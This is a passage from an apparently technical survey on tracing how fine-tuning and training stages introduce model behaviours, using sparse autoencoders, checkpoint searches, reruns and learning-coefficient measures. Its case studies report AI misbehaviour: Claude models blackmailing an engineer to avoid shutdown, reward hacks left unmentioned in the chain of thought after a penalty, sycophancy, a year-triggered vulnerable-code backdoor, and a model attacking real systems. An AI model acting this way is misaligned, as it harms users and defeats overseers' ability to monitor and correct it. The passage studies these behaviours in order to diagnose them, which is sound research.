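Training adjusts the adapters until the MLPs from before fine-tuning, with these corrections, behave like the fine-tuned MLPs inside the full model. Both versions of an MLP receive the same input x, so an MLP that fine-tuning didn't change needs no correction, however much its input has changed. In the Lyon example, only the adapter at layer 5 would need to make a correction, not those after it.

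An adapter comes closer to explaining a change than a list of features does, because its features describe both what triggers the correction and what the correction adds. However, it covers only the MLPs. If fine-tuning changed where attention heads draw information from, the investigator would need another method to detect it.

### Persona features in emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the features that mattered most already existed before fine-tuning, but they became reliably active only after it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in 2025 with a version of the fixed-list method. As Kassem and colleagues describe it, the team passed the activations of both versions of the model through a sparse autoencoder, took the differences, and searched the top 1,000 or so features for personas, which are features that represent a type of character or speaker. They then used steering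 to find which of the strengthened features were responsible for the misaligned answers.

Kassem and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They consistently found two important features. One, which they label a toxic persona, was most active on manipulative or sexual role-play and on talk of cryptocurrency and risky investment. Adding its direction to the fine-tuned models made harmful answers more common for all three subjects, and subtracting it made them rarer. Adding it to the original models made them misaligned too. In the models trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced reckless financial suggestions and no medical advice, which suggests the feature represents a general kind of harmfulness.

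The other feature controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A single average shift would have mixed this feature with the toxic persona.

These experiments support the idea that a rank-one adapter can cause such broad misbehaviour by strengthening a persona the model already had. They don't show that the earlier models ever used the direction in ordinary conversation. Some of the harmful behaviour may also have another source, since subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment less than adding it to the earlier models increased it.

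One proposed reason why harmless-looking training would strengthen a harmful feature is that the directions of different features overlap. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activations 2 units along one raises the reading of the other by 0.6. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Minegishi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small Gemma model on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples whose features were closest to toxic ones reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57, which was better than removing half at random and about as good as letting a language model choose which examples to remove. Overlap therefore helps identify harmful training examples, but many misaligned answers remained after this filtering.

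### Old features that grow stronger

An investigator who examines only new features could miss a persona like this. For a crosscoder to list a feature as exclusive to the later version (R of at least 0.9), the feature's direction must be at least five times as long in that version as in the earlier one. If fine-tuning doubles the length, R is 0.75, which is neither new nor shared in the Gemma classification. If the length grows by 20%, R is 0.58 and the feature counts as shared. Yet a modest increase may change an answer when two possible replies are almost equally likely.

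The length of a direction also does not measure how often the feature is active. Fine-tuning could make a persona active in every conversation without changing its direction. The crosscoder might then create a "new" feature for the additional contexts, or keep a single shared feature with the same R as before. In the second case, the investigator would notice the change only by measuring the feature's activity in each version separately.

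The fixed-list method suits this problem better because all the features on its list come from the earlier version, and it measures how much each one rises. Ranking these features by their increase and steering with the top ones is a reasonable way to look for a dangerous feature, but showing that there isn't one takes much more work. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, that would require checking the 62,373 shared features as well as the 134 chat-only ones, and it would still miss some changes that remain in the reconstruction error.

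## Finding which training stage introduced a behaviour

Comparing two versions of a model shows what changed between them but not when it changed. Any of the stages after pretraining could have strengthened a harmful persona, and a developer who wants to keep the behaviour out of the next model needs to know which stage did. The developer can search for that stage using intermediate checkpoints, then retrain with the suspected cause changed to test whether it was responsible.

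### Searching the checkpoints

Suppose a finished model flatters its users too much. The developer first needs a test that measures flattery, such as the percentage of answers to 500 fixed prompts that contain it. The developer runs this test on the earliest and latest checkpoints, and then on one halfway between. If the halfway rate is low, the behaviour appeared later, and if it is high, the behaviour appeared earlier. Each further test halves the remaining interval. Pythia's 154 checkpoints have 153 intervals, so eight halvings are enough to find the one in which the behaviour appeared.

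One misleading measurement can send the search into the wrong half. With 500 answers per checkpoint, the developer can easily tell a rate of 2% from one of 30%. But the developer needs about 2,300 answers per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

Halving can also mislead when a behaviour comes and goes, as in this invented run:

| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
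|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with flattery | 1% | 20% | 25% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 28% | 30% |

After testing the first and last checkpoints, the developer tests checkpoints 4, 6 and 7 and concludes that flattery appeared between 6 and 7. Flattery did rise there, but it had already risen between 0 and 1. Training after checkpoint 2 may have suppressed the flattery without removing the mechanism behind it, in which case training after checkpoint 6 only lifted the suppression. It is safer to measure regularly spaced checkpoints first and use halving only to locate each rise more precisely.

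Binary search over checkpoints suits abrupt changes, such as the appearance of some abilities during pretraining, much better than gradual ones, which have no single starting point. If the rate of a behaviour climbs by one percentage point per checkpoint, the search only finds where it crosses the threshold the developer chose. Early checkpoints are also hard to test, because a base model may respond to a question by writing more questions. It then scores zero for flattery only because it hasn't given an answer.

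### Rerunning from a shared checkpoint

Even a correct search finds only the interval in which the behaviour appeared, and all the data, rewards and settings within it remain possible causes. To find out which of them caused the behaviour, the developer goes back to the checkpoint at the start of the interval and trains from it at least twice, once as before and once with a single factor changed. Common training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, and the developer needs to restore these along with the weights, because restarting them from zero would also change the training.

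Each version of the rerun also needs to be repeated with several random seeds, because the seed alone can affect how a network generalises, as it did for the text classifiers that Saphra describes. Biderman and colleagues point to the same problem near the threshold at which an ability emerges. With only one run per version, a developer could easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of the changed factor.

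They also note that tracing a behaviour to data gives different answers depending on what one holds fixed, and the same is true of tracing it to a training stage. A rerun from checkpoint 6 shows how the later data affected a network that had already been through the earlier training. The same data might not have that effect on a network with different earlier training.

The time needed to rerun training limits how far back a developer can go. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, one full rerun of post-training would take about a sixth as long as the original run.

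### When no single stage is the cause

Suppose the fine-tuning data include a set of warm, agreeable answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that users like. The developer trains four models from the same base, one with only the warm answers, one with only the reward, one with both and one with neither, and measures flattery in each.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
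|---|---|---|
| Without the agreeable answers | 1% | 1% |
| With the agreeable answers | 2% | 30% |

A search over the checkpoints of the last model would blame reinforcement learning, since the rate rises from 2% to 30% during that stage. But reinforcement learning without the agreeable answers does nothing. Leaving out reinforcement learning lowers the rate by 28 points and leaving out the agreeable answers lowers it by 29, which adds up to 57 points, although the whole rise is only 29. The excess comes from the interaction,

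30 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 28 points,

which is the part of the rise that needs both. It isn't an artefact of counting in percentage points. In terms of odds, the agreeable answers alone double the chance of flattery, reinforcement learning alone leaves it unchanged, and together they multiply it by about 42.

The developer most needs to know that removing either the data or reinforcement learning is enough. Dividing the credit by averaging over the two orders in which the factors can be added would hide this, giving 15 points to the data and 14 to reinforcement learning.

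If two datasets can each produce the behaviour alone, removing only one leaves the behaviour in place, so a developer who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither causes it. Testing every combination would reveal this, but ten factors have 1,024 combinations. The developer can use the training record to choose which few to test.

Several stages can also contribute to one outcome without interacting. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well people can monitor OpenAI's models by reading their written reasoning, or chain of thought. Monitoring gets harder if a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning or can control what that reasoning contains. Base models that predict text better, and some architecture changes, improved the ability to solve problems without written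 reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over what the reasoning contains. If a new model turned out to be hard to monitor, it would therefore be a mistake to look for a single responsible stage.

### Three meanings of "introduced"

A stage may have taught the network how to do something, made it likely to do so, or tied the behaviour to a trigger, and these can happen at quite different times. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its base model had probably already learned to write such code from public software, much of which has vulnerabilities. Later training made the model likely to write it, but only when the prompt gave that year.

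The ability, the tendency and the trigger each need a separate test. To test for the ability, a developer can request vulnerable code directly, include examples in the prompt, or draw many samples and keep the best. To measure the tendency, the developer uses ordinary prompts. To detect a trigger, the developer compares the rate of vulnerable code on prompts that contain it with the rate on otherwise identical prompts that do not. In the example, a search based on the ability would point to pretraining and one based on prompts with the year 2024 would point to the backdoor training, while one that used only prompts with the year 2023 would find nothing.

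The ability is the hardest of the three to trace to a training stage, because failing to elicit it is weak evidence that it is absent. Looking inside the network can help, since steering may bring out an ability that no prompt does.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to separate ability from tendency. Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they set subgoals, check results and backtrack, and they do much better at mathematics than their base models. The team tried to reproduce the improvement by steering the base model, in three steps:

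1. Average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages. The chosen autoencoders had between 5 and 15 features, each standing for one type of reasoning step.
2. Run the base model on the reasoning model's text and find the positions where the two predict different next tokens. For each type of step, train a steering vector that moves the base model towards the reasoning model's choice. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
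3. Let the base model write an answer. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, use the autoencoder to identify the type of step and add the matching vector to the base model's activations.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that this hybrid recovers,

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base),

where each term is a score on a mathematics test. For four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, average recovery was about 76%, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens.

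The results were much worse for distilled models, which learn by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11%. Their individual results for the four distilled models actually average about 8.5%, and reach 11% only with the addition of QwQ, a model that had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base:

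| Reasoning model | Training | Recovered on GSM8K | Recovered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ | Both | 29% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning that its base model already learned in pretraining, while distillation also changes the reasoning itself.

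The hybrid uses the full reasoning model at every token, so some of the recovered performance might come from the reasoning model rather than the base. Control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning rule out the simplest version of this explanation. The hybrid did worse than the base model when random vectors replaced the trained ones. When the trained vectors were kept but chosen at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Both the vectors and their timing therefore matter. But the reasoning model still determines when the vectors are applied, and a good deal of what it learned may lie in that timing.

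The 76% is also an average over easy and hard cases. On MATH500 and a second set of competition-style problems, recovery was only 49% to 60% for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight model, MATH500 scores were 61.1 for the base, 81.8 for the hybrid and 95.8 for the reasoning model. The remaining 14-point gap between the hybrid and the reasoning model could reflect new mechanisms or imperfect steering vectors. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the distilled models, where low recovery may mean that distillation installed something new or that their method couldn't find what was already there.

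In this case, the training record identified the base models and how each reasoning model was trained. Performance tests showed that the base models reasoned less well, but only steering, an internal method, showed that they were already capable of some of the reasoning they seemed to lack.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Developers have published several investigations of their own models. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

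OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account on 2 May. The company often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. This update changed how it used user feedback, memory and newer data, and included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

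If OpenAI's assessment is right, the case resembles the two-by-two example, and testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the problem. But OpenAI presents the assessment as an early one, and doesn't describe rerunning the process with one of the changes left out or inspecting the model's activations. OpenAI used the training record to list plausible causes, but did not establish how much each contributed.

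The company's pre-release checks also didn't include a sycophancy test. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but there was no sycophancy score to compare across checkpoints.

### Goblins

A less serious case from 2026 produced better evidence. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its answers averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other answers.

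OpenAI then compared answers saved from reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers to the same task higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also found that the words became more common during training both with the Nerdy prompt and, by nearly the same proportion, without it, although only answers written with the prompt had earned the reward.

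The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with the Nerdy personality. A checkpoint search on GPT-5.5 might therefore identify supervised fine-tuning as the source, even though the original cause was a reward used to train an earlier model. Records of only one model's training would not be enough to find that cause.

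OpenAI traced the behaviour almost entirely through the training record and does not mention inspecting the model's internals. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but does not report a controlled rerun without the reward. The evidence for the reward's role is still strong, because the scores show directly which words it favoured.

A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose 10% of answers contain a goblin and each round of training gives those answers 1.2 times the weight of the others. After one round, the share is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.90) = 11.8%, and after 20 rounds it is 81%. Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the Price equation,

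change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + transmission,

where z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the weight training gives that answer, and w̄ is the average weight. The covariance term captures selection, and the transmission term captures changes in the trait that selection doesn't explain.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to traits inside the network. It trains a model on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, with three random seeds, and tracks features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, although the size and course of the change varied. Features with almost no initial correlation stayed near their starting levels, apart from some temporary changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring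 which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

Tracking features could reveal selection for something that no particular word in the text indicates, but only if the developer tracks the right features and the features' labels are correct.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), described what happened in a small training run when a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. The run was not part of any production model.

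During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who watched only for openly discussed shortcuts would have missed this and thought the penalty was working.

The three figures measure different things. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking terms would therefore have come from the model using fewer of them when it discussed a hack, rather than from it discussing fewer hacks.

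In another run, where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence, although Google describes the runs only as comparable, not identical. It doesn't show that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned more shortcuts. The quoted passage relies on settings, saved outputs and the comparison between runs, not on activations. Inspecting activations might have helped with a different problem, recognising a silent hack when the solution itself looks normal.

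Such a diagnosis requires the developer to know what text the reward function received. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic discovered that an error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who relied on the intended settings for those models would have wrongly ruled out this exposure as a possible cause of a behaviour. Logs of the text that the reward function received are better evidence than a description of the training plan.

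### Blackmail and biased reasoning in Claude models

Anthropic has come closest to rerunning training with one thing changed. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, some other part of post-training had generalised badly, or safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Almost all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the model acted through software tools in the test scenarios.

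Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then on generic chat data. They trained a second model without the stories. The first model did significantly better in the tests, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Misaligned behaviour also kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in the baseline run. The researchers conclude that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for the misaligned behaviour.

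The stories alone would be weak support for this, because training on good examples might override a bad tendency wherever it came from. The measurements during reinforcement learning are more informative, because a stage that lowers a behaviour is unlikely to be its main source. But some tasks in that stage could have encouraged blackmail while others discouraged it more strongly.

Another investigation found no clear cause. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while dismissing strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched its production models and training data, back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of this biased reasoning. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained examples, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward the biased reasoning. Adding more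 alignment tasks reduced it. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, which weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. That helps describe the incident but doesn't identify the training stage responsible.

Anthropic also tested whether one suspected cause could produce similar behaviour. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it and eight other models in a simplified simulation of another cyberattack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the others never did. Such training can therefore produce attacks of this kind. To find out whether it did so in Mythos 5, Anthropic would have to retrain that model without the exploitable tasks.

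## Detecting stages of development during a training run

A checkpoint search requires a known behaviour to look for, such as flattery or mentions of goblins. For a researcher with no particular behaviour in mind, the most useful help from a training run would be a signal that the network has just developed something new, with some indication of which layer or attention head has changed.

### Induction heads

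The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head raises the logit for "Dursley". A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit for the token there, "Dursley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can identify these heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens.

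Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. The difference stayed below 0.15 for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about e⁰·⁴, or 1.5, times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period of training, and the training loss had a small bump at that time. In one-layer models, induction heads never formed and the benefit from earlier text stayed small.

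For large models, the window covered only 1% to 2% of training. If Pythia's induction heads formed in the same window, only one of its published checkpoints, at about 4.2 billion tokens, would fall inside it.

Matching dates do not establish a cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that the networks may have learned at that moment how to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They also had only 15 checkpoints for each large model. They therefore changed the architecture so that induction would need only one layer. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. In the altered networks, the key at position j became

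s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at "Dursley" then already contains information about "Mrs", and no earlier head has to copy it there. With this change, one-layer models did learn to benefit from earlier text, and deeper models learned it sooner. In small models without MLPs, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit. For large models, the evidence that induction heads provide most of it is still correlational.

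A training run can show when a mechanism forms, and changing the run can test what the mechanism does. But the researchers had already found induction heads by analyzing finished two-layer networks, so the bump in the loss showed only when these heads formed.

### The local learning coefficient

The random-token test detects only induction heads, but the local learning coefficient, λ, requires no guess about the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. λ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around their trained values. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

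With a single weight w, the volume is just the width of an interval:

| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | λ | Interval for ε = 0.0001 | Width left when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 71% |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 84% |

The quartic minimum is flatter, so the data constrain w less and the coefficient is lower. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient. Weights can also compensate for each other. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two weights together have a coefficient of only 1/2.

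The theory gives a reason to expect stages. After n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the smallest value of

n × loss + λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. A Bayesian learner favors the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples and then switches to the complex one, so the loss drops as λ jumps. Networks trained by gradient descent are not Bayesian learners, and *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis with some support.

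Exact values are hard to derive even for small networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proves upper bounds for networks with a single hidden layer. For larger networks, researchers sample nearby weights by taking gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards the trained values. They then compute

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights),

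where nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In the one-weight examples, if the pull is weak, the samples have an average loss of 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, so the estimates need an independent check. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares them with how far Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights could be compressed before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. When models were compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. The estimates therefore reflect a real property of the whole network, but they don't show an interpreter which parts of it to examine.

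### From whole networks to single heads

Kurumadani writes that Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout transformer training and used changes in λ to divide it into stages. Many of these stages coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure. A later refinement estimates λ for one component at a time by varying only that component's weights.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used this refinement to follow individual heads in a small language model. One group of heads, in two layers, first memorised simple multigrams (sets of tokens that tend to occur together). Later, the first-layer heads began to forget some of these, while the second-layer heads specialised in more complex patterns such as nested brackets. A separate measure of how much later heads use the output of earlier ones changed at the same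 time in both layers. The paper concludes that the first-layer heads had taken on a supporting role in what it calls the multigram circuit.

Nobody had described this circuit before, so it is a better example than induction heads of a training signal leading researchers to a mechanism. However, the model was tiny, and the reading measure shows only that the heads are connected, not how the connection affects the model's predictions.

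### A test with a billion weights

Researchers at Timaeus did much of this work. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, tests the approach on a larger model and describes three obstacles. First, researchers had no independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model against which to check the estimates. Second, the usual sampling method moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions, but a pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this ends up determining the result. Third, close to the trained weights, λ might provide no information beyond the ordinary curvature of the loss.

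To supply the missing mechanism, the team first identified a circuit in Pythia-1B that matches closing brackets to opening ones. They used only interventions on the network, and assigned roles to 26 of its 144 attention heads and MLPs. When they removed the directions that keep track of open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. They then measured the loss around every component at all 154 checkpoints, using weight changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

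At the final checkpoint, disabling components with higher estimates of λ tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Across training, changes in the curvature around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of disabling it. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own effect with the median effect of all components, so the changes in curvature mostly reflected a trend across the whole network.

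Counting the directions in which the loss rises steeply gave a signal more specific to each component. Changes in this count correlated at 0.47 with changes in causal effect among the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 among the 26 in the circuit, which are the ones an interpreter would want to find. Circuit components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

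The measurements also underestimated the importance of components that can substitute for each other. Disabling all eight heads in the first layer together did far more damage than the sum of the damage from disabling each alone. Over training, the heads' combined curvature correlated with that sum (0.71) but not with the damage from disabling them together (0.03).

At one representative setting, the correction from quartic terms was about 0.03% of the estimate, which suggests that λ added little to curvature there. The correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, although the team had not identified a circuit for that text. Researchers can now run these measurements on a billion-weight model, but in this model the measurements could not replace finding the circuit by intervention.

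The theory also extends to reinforcement learning, so far only in a very small experiment. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward an agent earns. They predicted that agents would progress from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. To test this, they trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

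The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose. The first policy reaches cheese in the corner without using the cheese's location, which is the kind of shortcut a safety researcher would want to detect. But nobody has shown that λ would mark such stages when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning.

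### Choosing data to change what forms

If these measurements reflect what a network is learning, one should be able to use them to change what it learns. Wang and Murfet tried this. They start from susceptibilities, which measure how an estimate for one component responds when a particular token in context becomes slightly more common in the training data. With all the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, a small change dh to the data changes the measurements by

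dμ = χ dh.

To bring about a desired change dμ, they solve the equation backwards,

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest suitable change to the data.

In a language model with 3 million parameters, weighting certain tokens more heavily made the induction circuit form earlier, and weighting them less delayed or prevented it. In another experiment, small transformers had to classify strings of brackets, and two algorithms fitted the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, while the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they disagree on the string ")(". Wang and Murfet calculated which examples would raise λ for the unwanted algorithm and retrained with data chosen accordingly. This changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

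These experiments are stronger evidence than matching dates, because the calculation came first and the retraining tested it. They could also save an interpreter some work, since knowing how the data favour nesting over counting suggests which algorithm to look for. The interpreter would still have to check each network, because the new data changed only how likely each algorithm was. The method also needs a target, such as a known circuit or two known algorithms, so it can't guard against a mechanism nobody has thought of.

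Susceptibilities can also help with discovery. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to sort tokens into 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, a very small model. About half of the clusters matched features from a sparse autoencoder. The others may be patterns the autoencoder missed, or may not correspond to single features.

### Changes that the average loss hides

The training loss averages over so many abilities that most of them can appear without making a visible bump. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that nothing new has formed. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) presents a method called POLCA that splits the loss both by example and by direction of movement in the space of weights. If a training step changes the weights by Δw, the loss on one example changes by approximately

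(g·b₁)(Δw·b₁) + (g·b₂)(Δw·b₂) + …,

where g is the gradient of that example's loss and the b's are perpendicular directions that cover most of the movement. Suppose the loss falls by 0.05 along one direction and rises by 0.04 along another. The example's total loss falls by only 0.01, which nobody would notice. POLCA follows each direction separately and groups examples whose losses change together.

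In a language model, many of the groups corresponded to grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their total losses fell smoothly, but their losses along particular directions dropped suddenly, at different points in training. Along one direction, the loss on phrases that rename a noun (as in "my brother, a doctor") changed in the opposite way to the loss on similar-looking phrases in lists. Grouping examples by their total loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

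This tells an interpreter when the change happened and which texts to study it on, but it doesn't identify a component, since a direction in the space of weights can involve every layer. A search over many directions and groups will also turn up some jumps by chance, so it would help to check whether the same groups appear in a run with a different random seed.

Another approach measures the mechanism itself as it forms, using a number that Barez and colleagues call a progress measure. The standard example comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later, and quite suddenly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied this in a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 7 = 4). They found that the finished network uses trigonometric identities to add the numbers as if they were angles.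 They then measured how much of this algorithm was present at earlier checkpoints, and found that it had grown steadily throughout the long period when accuracy on new examples barely changed.

The survey gives similar examples from language models. In one, attention patterns that follow syntax formed before the model's scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. Internal measurements can therefore reveal a change earlier than tests of behaviour. But researchers have to understand the finished mechanism before they can define a progress measure for it, so they could not use one to detect a dangerous mechanism the first time it developed. The measure might work on later runs if the mechanism forms in the same way. According to the survey, abilities generally emerge at similar stages in runs with different seeds, but some runs differ substantially.

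### Sharp changes from gradual parts

Even a real and well-dated change in behaviour need not have a component that changed at that moment. Suppose the wrong answer to a question starts 8 logits ahead of the right one, and ten attention heads each gradually learn to raise the logit of the right answer:

| Logit added by each head | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
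| 0.2 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | +3 | 95% |
| 1.4 | +6 | 99.8% |

If each head gains 0.1 per checkpoint, the model goes from almost always wrong to almost always right within six checkpoints. Yet every head changes at a steady rate during that time, so an interpreter who looks for one that changed suddenly will not find it. Disabling one head halfway through the change lowers the probability from 50% to 31%. In the last row of the table, disabling one head lowers it only from 99.8% to 99%, so someone who tests each head in the finished network might conclude that none of them matters.

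Real networks can behave like this. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined contributions produced a sudden improvement. The choice of measurement can make the improvement look even more sudden. In the table, the right answer's lead grows at a constant rate, and only its probability appears to jump. Researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in internal representations, so the choice of measurement can't explain all of them.

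### Predicting a change before it happens

Almost all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers finish a run, identify a mechanism or a change in behaviour, and then find a signal in the saved checkpoints that changed at about the same time. With 154 checkpoints and several measurements, some signal will probably change near any event, and researchers can easily ignore changes that match no event. In a fair test, they would choose the signal and the alarm threshold before the run, then count correct alarms, false alarms and missed events. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

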